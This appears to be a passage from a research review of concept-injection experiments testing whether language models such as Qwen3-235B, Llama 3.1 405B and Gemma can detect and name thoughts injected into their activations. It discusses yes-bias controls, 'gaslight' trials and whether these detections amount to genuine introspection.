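*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports related evidence from Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied an injection, their middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as in uninjected trials. Later layers then weakened this signal.

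The two models reported up to 54% and 32% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% and 13% of trials. Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

An injection can itself make a model answer "yes" to strange questions, a problem that uninjected trials can't reveal. With injections at one layer and strength, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At some layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At others, it reported its own injections more often than it answered "yes" to any of these control questions, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain all of its detections.

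Macar and colleagues measured their trained vector's false-positive rate only on trials without an injection, so that rate can't rule out this kind of bias. Asking the same control questions with both vectors present would test for it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. In the usual test, only the injected trials are unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept but nobody intervenes on its activations. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

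Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states. A model could also detect injections reliably with a simple rule, such as reporting one whenever an activation is unusually long. The improvement in detection is still real, but the hidden ability might be a rule like this rather than introspection. Gaslight trials with the trained vector in place could show whether the vector helps Gemma distinguish injections from odd prompts or makes Gemma report injections more often in both cases.
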